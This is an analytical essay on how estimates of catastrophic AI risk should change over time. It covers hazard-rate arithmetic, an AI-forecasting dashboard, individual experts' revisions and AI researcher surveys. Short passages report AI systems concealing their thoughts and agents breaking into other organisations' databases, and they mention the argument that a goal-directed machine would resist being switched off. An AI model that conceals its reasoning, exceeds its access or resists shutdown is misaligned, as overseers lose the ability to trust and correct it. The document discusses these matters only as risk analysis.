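A hazard can be constant but unknown, like the bias of a bent coin. Suppose a person is sure that the hazard is constant but gives 50% credence to 2% a year and 50% to 0.1%. Their probability of catastrophe in the coming year is the average, 1.05%. A safe year has a probability of 98% under the higher hazard and 99.9% under the lower one, so each safe year multiplies the odds of the higher hazard by 0.981.

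After ten years without a catastrophe, their credence in the higher rate falls from 50% to 45%. It falls to 28% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred. Their estimate of the risk in the next year also falls, from 1.05% at the start to 0.96% after ten years, 0.63% after fifty and 0.34% after a hundred, even though both of the rates they consider possible are constant. So a person who believes the risk is constant but doesn't know how large it is should still expect to revise their estimate.

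This evidence becomes overwhelming over very long periods. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, as he explained in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1% a century throughout, the probability of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or roughly one in 540 million. Ord concluded that the natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century, provided that it has not been rising.

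AI has no such record. If only systems far more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe, surviving the years before anyone builds them is no evidence about which rate is correct, because those years would be safe at either rate. If the person in the example thinks there is a 10% probability that such systems existed throughout the past ten years, surviving those years lowers their credence in the higher rate from 50% to 49.6%, compared with 45% if the systems had certainly existed. The evidence will grow stronger once very powerful systems are in wide use, but slowly, because one year without a catastrophe changes the odds very little.

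### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at 1 in 10. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 for all risks together. He told Wiblin and colleagues that these were his own subjective estimates, which he kept apart from the scientific figures in the book. He published them because a word like "serious" could describe a risk of one in a million or a much larger one. He did not expect his arguments to force readers to accept the same numbers.

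Ord said in the same interview that he did not really think either AI or engineered pandemics could cause such a catastrophe in the following year, whereas a 1 in 10 risk spread evenly over a century would be about 0.1% a year. He got his 10% by multiplying two judgements, neither of which is a yearly rate: a 50% probability that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% probability that they then lose control of their future.

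Ord's estimates also allow for what people will do about the danger. He expected warning signs and near misses to alarm people into acting. If humanity mostly ignored the risks, he would put the total at about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. A treaty he had already expected would therefore give him no reason to lower his estimate, which should change only if people respond better or worse than he expected.

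Ord's definition also makes survival harder to interpret. He dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer prevent the loss. That moment may come long before anyone dies, so a year that looked safe might later turn out to have been the year of the catastrophe.

Ord wrote that each estimate in his table "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", so his 1 in 10 for AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. A commenter on the post took the factor of 3 to describe how far Ord thought new information could move him. On that reading, Ord was warning that his 1 in 10 might change.

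Toby Ord reviewed his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He judged that the risk from climate change had gone down, the risk from nuclear war had gone up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and "none of them have moved that far".

Ord used climate change as an example of a risk that had both changed and become better understood. Humanity had lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees. This lowered the estimated probability of extreme warming, although the climate's actual sensitivity had not changed.

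Ord described some changes that lowered the risk from AI and others that raised it. Governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another, and he feared they would push laboratories into riskier releases. The shift from game-playing systems to language models had mixed effects. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, although developers still have to make them act on those values. It was also reassuring that language models were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions, though Ord expected that people could turn them into agents. Companies have since done so, which removes much of that reassurance. His unchanged estimate of 1 in 10 could therefore reflect several large changes that roughly cancelled out, or a moderate change hidden by rounding.

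In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, although he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He meant AI that is able to take over the world and at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. If this is roughly what he meant in 2020 by something more intelligent than humanity, he now gives it the same 50% chance by 2038 that he then gave it over a century. If the other factor is still 20%, the risk would reach his earlier 10% by 2038. Ord has not drawn this conclusion, and he may have changed his mind about the 20%. But the calculation shows that expecting the technology sooner can raise the estimated yearly risk several times over, even if it seems no more dangerous.

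### Models with a fixed rate or a single spike

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation, so it accumulates year by year. The danger from asteroids is an example, and the formula for a constant hazard suits it well. A step risk comes all at once with a particular event. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk that either ends in catastrophe or gives people a friendly superintelligence strong enough to remove the other risks.

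In McAleese's model, superintelligence would have had a 50% probability of causing an existential catastrophe if someone had built it in 2022. Each year of alignment research lowers that by about one percentage point, so the risk would be 34% in 2038 and near zero after fifty years. The hazard in a given year is then a product:

hazard = P(superintelligence arrives that year, if not earlier) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives then)

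If the probability of arrival in 2038 is 5%, the hazard for that year is 0.05 × 0.34, or 1.7%. News of a breakthrough that raised the probability of arrival to 20% would raise the hazard to 6.8%, even though alignment would be no harder. McAleese calls both the 50% and the yearly improvement very uncertain, and the straight line between them is a guess. The model also assumes a single decisive event. Ord mentions that people might instead gradually hand more and more power to AI systems, which would look much more like a state risk.

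Another kind of model has a limited period of high risk. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster science is worth the danger from engineered viruses. In this model, the yearly risk jumps when the technology for designing such viruses arrives, which begins a "time of perils". Ord argues that a similar period, which he calls the "precipice", cannot last more than a handful of centuries. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 40% probability of surviving five centuries and a 16% probability of surviving ten.

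To see whether forecasters expect such a period, Clancy recovers yearly risks from forecasts with different deadlines. If P₁ is the probability of the event by one date and P₂ the probability by another date n years later, the average hazard h between them satisfies

(1 − h)ⁿ = (1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)

The right-hand side is the probability of still being safe at the second date for someone who was safe at the first.

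Clancy's forecasts come from a 2022 tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions, debated long-range risks. The experts put the probability of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. By the formula, these forecasts imply a hazard of about 0.15% a year until 2030, 0.35% from 2031 to 2050 and only 0.05% after that, which looks like a time of perils. The superforecasters' figures of 0.25%, 1.5% and 4% imply a much flatter hazard of 0.03%, 0.06% and 0.05% a year over the same periods.

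### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), launched on 11 September 2026, is designed to produce estimates that change. It is a web dashboard on which four AI models forecast catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains how it works. The models are the highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, limited to one per model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

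Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reruns its forecasts every week. Each AI model chooses its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their median for periods from six months to the rest of the century. It also includes forecasts that assume faster or slower growth in AI capability. The institute argues for using AI models because the best ones are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters and can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue. That accuracy was measured on questions with known answers, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

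On 10 September, the four models' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe, again defined as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, were 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must each have given at least 4.5%, three times Opus 5's estimate.

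Clancy's formula turns these medians into yearly hazards. For 2031 to 2050,

(1 − h)²⁰ = (1 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.0047) = 0.9444

which gives h = 0.29%. The same calculation gives about 0.14% a year between September 2027 and the end of 2030, and 0.14% again from 2051 to 2100. The hazard thus starts at 0.01% for the first twelve months, rises about fourteenfold, doubles, and then halves.

The yearly risk in these forecasts does not stay constant. If the first year's 0.01% applied every year, the total by 2100 would be 0.7% instead of 12.3%. AI's forecast share of the total risk also grows. The models' median forecast for a catastrophe of this size from any cause was 0.04% within twelve months and 8.5% by 2050, so AI's share rises from about a quarter to about 70%.

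The lower hazard after 2050 may reflect uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous, rather than a prediction that the world will become safer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 14.5% probability that AI will carry a constant hazard of 2.4% a year from 2031 onwards, and otherwise no hazard at all. Adding the 0.47% for the years before 2031 gives totals of 6.0% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, the same as AIRO's medians. The average hazard falls in this example, even though the danger never declines, because the longer people survive, the more probable it becomes that they live in the safe world. An expectation of better safeguards could produce the same medians, so the medians alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

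The launch post gives estimates from a single day. Harford's column from the same autumn put AI forecasters' probability of about a billion deaths by 2050 at under 5%. If that figure came from a later AIRO run, the estimate had dropped by more than a percentage point within weeks. The reason would be hard to identify, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and the group of models changes as new ones overtake old ones. Suppose the two middle forecasts for 2050 were both 6%, and a new model with a forecast of 7% replaced Opus 5. The median would rise to 6.5% even though no model had changed its forecast.

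### Constant in fact or only in wording

The risk from large asteroids is about as constant as a risk can be. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth in an average century is about one in 1.5 million. For the next hundred years, the probability is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers believe they have found all the asteroids of that size near the Earth and none is on course to hit it. So even this estimate fell once astronomers had searched, although no asteroid had changed its orbit.

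In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the estimated annual risk changes with AI's abilities and the safeguards in place. The survey covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If those rates stayed constant for a decade, the total risk would be about 3% and 14%, respectively. Even with the new abilities, the annual estimate fell back to 0.4% if companies added safeguards and governments required checks on orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. The researchers then tested existing models and found that they had already matched the virologists, which the median respondent had not expected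 before 2031.

The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026 gave median forecasts for an AI catastrophe of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Hadshar reports that superforecasters' medians for a similar question in the 2022 tournament were 0.01%, 0.73% and about 2.1%. The table shows the average hazards that follow from each set of forecasts. Because each forecast is a separate median, the resulting pattern may not match any one forecaster's beliefs.

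| Forecasters | Until the end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's four models, September 2026 | 0.11% a year | 0.29% a year | 0.14% a year |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.07% a year | 0.09% a year | 0.06% a year |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.001% a year | 0.04% a year | 0.03% a year |

The expert panel's forecasts imply a nearly constant hazard, but that hazard is an average over futures that the experts consider very different. Their probability for 2100 was five times as high for rapid AI progress as for slow. Their estimates should therefore move away from the average as they learn which future they are in.

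Most of the well-known personal estimates have a deadline but no yearly rate. Hubinger's covers a decade and Ord's a century. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's original estimate, which he later raised, runs to 2070. Amodei's 25% has no deadline, so nobody can convert it to a yearly rate or say how it should change after a year without catastrophe. The AIRO launch post describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction "within the next few decades", adding an outcome and a time frame that Amodei did not give.

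AIRO's dates make it possible to calculate how its probabilities should change if nothing surprising happens. After a safe year, the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 should fall from 0.47% to 0.46%. The probability for the next twelve months should rise from 0.01% to as much as 0.14% if the later hazard is spread evenly, and by less if it builds up gradually. In the even case, a headline in September 2027 could truthfully report that AI forecasters think a catastrophe in the coming year is fourteen times as likely as they did at launch, even though their view of the future had not changed.

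## How have individual experts changed their numbers, and why?

AIRO asks its models the same questions every week, but human experts are seldom so consistent. A typical expert gives a probability in an interview, then gives another a year or two later to a slightly different question, without explaining the difference. A few have made enough dated statements for a reader to trace how their estimates changed, though they often don't say why.

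### A doubling without a reason

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) puts the probability that six claims will all come true by 2070 at about 5%. The first is that people will become able to build AI systems that make plans, understand the world strategically and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in this way and cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. The fifth is that the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith reached the total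 by giving each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplying the results.

In May 2022, Joe Carlsmith added a note to his 2021 report saying that his estimate of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 had risen from about 5% to more than 10%, but he gave no reason. ChatGPT can't explain the increase, because OpenAI released it six months later. The passing of time can't explain it either, because a year without a catastrophe slightly lowers the estimate when the deadline is fixed. Both estimates were for the same outcome and deadline, which is rare, so he had really changed his mind.

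Carlsmith had warned that the 5% was a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". He reached it by multiplying the probabilities of six claims. If all six were equally probable, each would need a probability of 61% to give a total of 5%, and 68% to give 10%, so raising each by seven percentage points would double the result. That is a small change for claims that Carlsmith himself called imprecise. He later wrote an essay about revisions that people can predict. He has since left Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he wrote the report, for a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character.

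### The number Hinton believes and the one he gives

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said that year that there was about a 10% chance of AI having catastrophic consequences for humanity, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In June 2024 he gave two estimates. "I actually think the risk is more than 50 percent," he said of the existential threat, as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He added that he didn't usually say so because other people thought the risk was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at 10% to 20%.

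Six months later, *The Guardian* reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) that Hinton now gave a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. He said the pace of change was "much faster" than he had expected. His estimate was higher than the 10% he gave in 2023, and it was for a worse outcome. But it was the same range he had given in June, and far below his own impression of the risk.

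In September 2026, the day after Hubinger's post, Hinton told BBC Newsnight that 10% was "not unreasonable", though Harford also quotes his caveat that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he said 1% would be silly. He had once expected the danger to be 30 to 50 years away, and later 10 to 20. He now thought it might be ten years away or less, but did not explain why.

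Hinton's headline figure has hardly changed since 2023, but the yearly risk he considers reasonable may have tripled since December 2024. At that time, the bottom of his range was 10% over thirty years, an average hazard of 0.35% a year. If he was endorsing Hubinger's 10% with its ten-year deadline, that hazard had risen to 1.05% a year.

A month later Hinton was back to 10% to 20% over the coming decades. By then Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had attacked his predictions as wrong and unscientific. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Huang also called forecasts of AI doom "hurtful". According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replied in an interview with *The Guardian* and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. He said, as 凤凰网 reports it, that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey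 that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

The car comparison may explain why Hinton's range has been so steady. People would refuse the ride at either 10% or 20%, so if he wants them to refuse, he has little reason to adjust the figure. In the same interview, he described the break-in at Hugging Face as the kind of thing that had been pure fantasy a few years earlier. If he believes that and his range is still the same as in 2024, he is probably using it more as a warning than as an estimate he keeps updating.

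Hinton's way of deferring to others also affects how his public number can change. Suppose that his own figure is 50%, that the people he knows average 5%, and that he gives his own opinion a weight of 22%. The result is

0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% = 14.9%

which is in the middle of his range. If his acquaintances then moved to 10%, his public figure would rise to 18.8%, although he himself had learned nothing new about AI. That rise would be justified if they had found something out. If they had moved because a Nobel laureate was worried, he would be counting his own worry twice.

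### GPT-4 moved people in both directions

Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. The belief he is known to have held before ChatGPT is about when human-level AI would arrive. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that it had seemed decades or even centuries away, but that he now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. That same month, he told an Australian broadcaster that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%, without giving a time frame. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also quotes him as saying that year that "we don't know how much time we have."

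Two of the inputs to Bengio's 20% are public: a 50% probability that AI would reach human level within a decade, and a probability of more than 50% that it would then turn against humanity, or be used against humanity, on a large scale. These multiply to more than 25%, so some other input must have lowered the total, or he was speaking loosely. Like Ord's estimate, Bengio's depends heavily on how soon he expects human-level AI. If, before ChatGPT, he had given it only a 5% chance of arriving within a decade and kept his other inputs the same, the same reasoning would have produced 2%.

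GPT-4 had the opposite effect on some people who were already worried. One respondent in a forum discussion lowered their probability of doom from about 30% to about 25%, without defining doom or giving a time frame. The main reason was that governments had begun to take AI seriously, which the respondent had not predicted. GPT-4's abilities surprised the respondent less, except that it could handle images as well as text, and did not change when they expected powerful AI to arrive. The respondent also worried less about misaligned AI over the next five years and more about people misusing AI, because language models did not seem to pursue goals of their own by default.

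Another participant had also become less worried because of the change in politics, but only moderately, since powerful AI now seemed closer. This participant had also been encouraged by ChatGPT, because using human ratings to train it to behave reasonably had worked better than expected. Then the participant read an account of such training by Sherjil Ozair, formerly of DeepMind. Developers first train a "reward model" to predict the ratings, but larger language models get better at exploiting its mistakes, so the developers must keep collecting ratings and retraining it. Alignment now looked harder again to the participant, because ChatGPT's good behaviour had taken a lot of work that the public had not seen.

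Bengio and the first respondent reacted to the same events, and neither necessarily made a mistake, because each changed their estimate in response to what surprised them. Bengio had not expected such capable machines so soon. The respondent had expected this progress but not the reaction from governments.

### A coin flip based on open questions

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) wrote that he believes "there's about a 50% chance we all die" because of the development of AI smarter than people. He thinks human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He uses the 50% to express that several basic debates about AI safety are still unresolved, and does not claim it is precise.

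According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks a system could kill everyone with just four skills: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other systems. He considers these very close to what AI companies deliberately train for, and says concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models. If he is right about concealment, that would be evidence that alignment is going badly.

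A probability based on ignorance would normally change a lot as people learn more. Irving doesn't expect this to happen in time, because he thinks the debates will stay open until it is too late to change course. His 50% could therefore stay the same for years without being well supported. A sceptic might answer that unresolved debates don't justify 50% in particular. Two people can agree that a question is open and still start from 5% and 50%, and they can't tell who is closer just from the question being open.

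What the figure measures also seems to have changed. The essay gave 50% as the chance that "we all die", but in mid-October Irving gave it on X as the chance if someone creates superintelligence. Assuming that AI short of superintelligence could not kill everyone, the two are equal only if he is certain that someone will create superintelligence. If he thought that was 80% likely, for example, the overall chance would be 40%.

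### Low estimates that stayed low

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01% in April 2024 and called it less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Taken literally, the comparison implies a much smaller number. Ord puts the chance of an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth in the next hundred years at one in 150 million at most. LeCun's reason is that even a superintelligent machine would have no inborn desire to preserve itself. Critics reply that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once off. Both sides are making claims about how capable systems will behave, so evidence could bear on the dispute.

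The founder of 15.ai, a software engineer who goes by 15, is a rarer case of someone announcing that their number had not changed. In September 2026, 15 admired the recent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but kept a P(doom) below 1%, meaning the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. 15 keeps the number low in the belief that people will always find ways to intervene as AI advances. Someone who holds this view would see almost no evidence of danger in a brilliant proof, and much stronger evidence in a failure to shut down a misbehaving system.

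Huang gave no number of his own. He objected that Hinton's 10% figure came from neither science nor research, and that a scientist saying it did not make it scientific. Hinton largely agrees, since he says nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. But even if the 10% has no scientific basis, that doesn't support a lower number. Huang also runs a company that sells the chips AI developers depend on.

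### Looking for the first time

The mathematician Timothy Gowers had always worried more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he admits that part of him had been avoiding the question. He feared that an answer such as 30% within five years would oblige him to act, and wondered how he could face his young grandson if he didn't. He compares this to the time, long ago, when he refused to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

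In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Gowers mainly argued that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants. He now thinks most of his arguments were the kind that first come to mind, and that people who had studied the subject had long had replies to them. The conversation was never published, and it does not seem to have changed Gowers's mind much.

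Gowers changed his view partly because of a request from a colleague. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new institute. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he should be and thought he should find out. He then read Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within a day and found it better than he had expected. He also learned details of the Hugging Face break-in that he had been, in his own words, too lazy to read about.

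Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position. His account is mostly about how a person comes to take a question seriously. Most of the arguments that moved him had existed for years, and only the break-in was new. This change shows that he had not carefully considered his earlier view, but it is little evidence of whether AI became more dangerous in 2026.

### One revision, item by item

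A forum author published the most detailed revision, raising P(doom) from 3.38% in 2025 to 17.42% in 2026. The author considers eleven claims, each of which would block the route to catastrophe if true, such as that human-level AI is not coming soon or that aligning superintelligence is manageable. Multiplying the probabilities that each claim is false gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026.

Some of the year's events made the author more pessimistic. AI agents had improved greatly and made breakthroughs in mathematics, which made a long delay before human-level AI seem less likely. More intelligent systems had also taken actions that they admitted were wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases, which slightly weakens the hope that intelligence brings moral goodness. But the author was encouraged that a series of serious but survivable incidents had put developers and officials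 on alert, which suggests that dangers will appear gradually, with some time to respond. The author still gives only a 30% probability that people would identify and stop a misaligned system in time. For most of the eleven claims, the author reports no notable change.

The rest of the increase came from what happened after the multiplication. In 2025 the author had cut 37.5% to 3.38% for three reasons. Past prophecies of the end of the world had all failed, superforecasters gave low estimates, and neither AI developers nor government officials seemed alarmed. In 2026 the author dropped the comparison with past prophets, few of whom were leading scientists warning about their own field. The author also dropped the argument from silence, partly because it now seemed naive and partly because the silence had ended. More than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories had signed a statement in July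 asking the US government to help pace AI progress. That left the superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. The author gave this a weight of 60%:

0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The new answers on the eleven claims account for roughly 0.7 to 1.9 points of the 14-percentage-point rise, depending on which change is counted first. The total would have risen only to about 4% with the new answers and the old method, but to 15.5% with the old answers and the new method. The author admits that the weight of 60% is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9.1%, so the choice of weight affects the total more than a year of changes to the answers on the eleven claims.

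### Which causes are evidence about the world

| Person | Outcome and deadline | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% (April 2021) | More than 10% (May 2022) | None in the note |
| Hinton, after deferring to others | Catastrophic consequences, no deadline; later, extinction within 30 years | About 10% (2023) | 10–20% (December 2024) | Faster progress than expected |
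| Bengio | Catastrophic outcome, no deadline | No figure, but human-level AI seemed far off | About 20% (July 2023) | Human-level AI may come much sooner |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of AI; outcome decided in 2–10 years | No figure | About 50% (October 2026) | Basic debates unresolved |
| Forum respondent | Not defined | About 30% | About 25% (after GPT-4) | Governments' reaction |
| Forum author | "Doom", roughly by 2050 | 3.38% (2025) | 17.42% (2026) | New way of combining opinions |
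| 15 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Below 1% | Below 1% (September 2026) | People will intervene |

Hinton and Bengio attribute their changed estimates to faster progress in AI's abilities. That progress is evidence about the world, but mainly about timing. It should raise an estimate with a near deadline more than one with a distant deadline, and it need not change a person's view of how dangerous the technology will be once it exists.

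Evidence about alignment bears more directly on that danger, but it plays a small part in the reasons people give. Irving mentions concealment, the forum author mentions misbehaving agents, and the participant who had been encouraged by ChatGPT changed direction after reading one comment by an engineer. This evidence is harder to interpret than a rise in ability, because good behaviour may mean either that a system is safe or that training has hidden the problem.

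A political response is also evidence about the world, but unlike the others, it can change the risk itself. When governments react, a forecaster learns how they behave, and the world also becomes somewhat better protected. If the reaction fades, an estimate that fell because of it should rise again.

People who defer to others get their evidence secondhand. Learning that well-informed people are worried is a good reason to worry more if they reached their views independently rather than by all reading the same essay. The forum participant who was reassured by Hinton and Bengio's support had feared that people in AI safety might be cranks. Losing that fear should by itself have raised the participant's P(doom), even though the change in politics lowered it.

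When a person first pays attention to the question, as Gowers did, or finds a better method, as the forum author believes they did, their number can change even if the world hasn't. The new number can still be better, because working through an argument, like computing a digit of π, reveals something that was already settled. But such a change isn't evidence that the danger has grown, and an outsider who has already studied the arguments can learn little from it.

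An expert's number can change without new evidence if the definition of doom changes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a P(doom) of 5% to 50% in October 2026, depending on what counts as doom. The wider definition includes every way people might ruin their own future with AI playing some causal part. An interviewer who used the narrow definition one year and the wide one the next could report a tenfold rise even if Aaronson had not changed his mind.

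### Who gets noticed

These histories are a poor guide to how experts in general have changed their estimates, since many are well known because the number moved or was startling. A scientist whose estimate stays at 2% rarely writes an essay about it, and few editors would publish one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to more than 80% in roughly two years, and a change like that is much more memorable than an estimate that stays the same.

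An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that in a given year, 100 of 1,000 researchers raise their estimates, 100 lower theirs by the same amount and 800 keep theirs, so the average does not change. If half of those who raised their estimates say so in public, along with a tenth of those who lowered theirs and 1% of the rest, the public will hear from 50 people who became more worried, 10 who became less worried and 8 who did not change their estimates. Nearly three quarters of the public accounts will describe growing worry.

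Career changes add to the effect, because people who become worried often move into AI safety, where journalists look for quotations, while people who stop worrying tend to return to other work. To find out whether experts as a group have become more worried, researchers have to choose whom to survey before knowing how their views will change, then ask them the same question each time.

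## Have panels of forecasters revised their estimates as AI advanced?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has sent almost identical questions to researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they had spoken publicly about risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

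Respondents estimated when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts averages the answers to each survey into one forecast. The year in which the probability reached 50% was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, but thirteen years earlier between the last two, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

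AI Impacts told respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes for humanity ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, and again in 2022 and 2023.

These results are consistent because AI Impacts' question assumes the machines exist and sets no deadline. Suppose a researcher raises the probability of such machines by 2050 from 40% to 55%, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they would cause disaster soon after arriving. Their probability of disaster by 2050 then rises from 2% to 2.75%, but their answer to AI Impacts' question is still 5%.

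The thirteen-year change is less certain than it looks because the answers depended heavily on the question's wording. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which the probability would reach 50%, and the other half for the probability by certain years. The first half put the 50% point 17 years away, while the second half's answers put it 34 years away. The wording therefore made a bigger difference than the year between surveys, when ChatGPT came out. The change since 2022 still looks real, because AI Impacts combined the two wordings in both surveys, and even 34 years is less than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

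Another question asked when all occupations would be fully automated, which sounds like nearly the same event as high-level machine intelligence. The 50% date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still about seventy years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Adamczewski (2024) adds, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, that an analyst must make several judgement calls to turn each person's answers into a curve and then combine the curves. Of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both editions, 21 were forecast to happen earlier than before and 11 later, and the average change was only one year.

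### A steady median and the people behind it

A median of 5% in three editions is weak evidence that AI researchers hold a settled view of the risk.

A median depends only on the middle answer, so it can stay the same even when many people change their estimates. If 45 of 100 researchers say 1%, ten say 5% and 45 say 10%, the median is 5%. If the 45 most worried then all go from 10% to 50%, the median is still 5%, although the mean rises from about 5.5% to 23.5%. Because real answers cluster on round numbers, a median can also stay the same for years and then double when a few people change their answers. Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the median was 10% on one wording and 5% on the others.

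The pool of respondents also changed. AI Impacts had 738 respondents from two conferences in 2022, and in 2023 it invited authors from six conferences and journals. Even if all 738 had returned, they would have made up only 27% of the new sample. They could all have doubled their estimates from 5% to 10% without moving the median if most of the newcomers said 5%. Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool had no notable effect on opinions about timing, which makes such a coincidence less likely, but ruling it out would require following individuals across surveys.

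Critics more often make a different complaint, that worried people are more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods answers this well. The group wrote to about 20,000 researchers without mentioning risk in the invitation, paid those who took part, and got responses from 15%. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure. But if people who have barely considered the subject give the same figure as everyone else, 5% may be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but not negligible". Such an estimate wouldn't change much as AI advanced, because few respondents would have based it on what AI could do.

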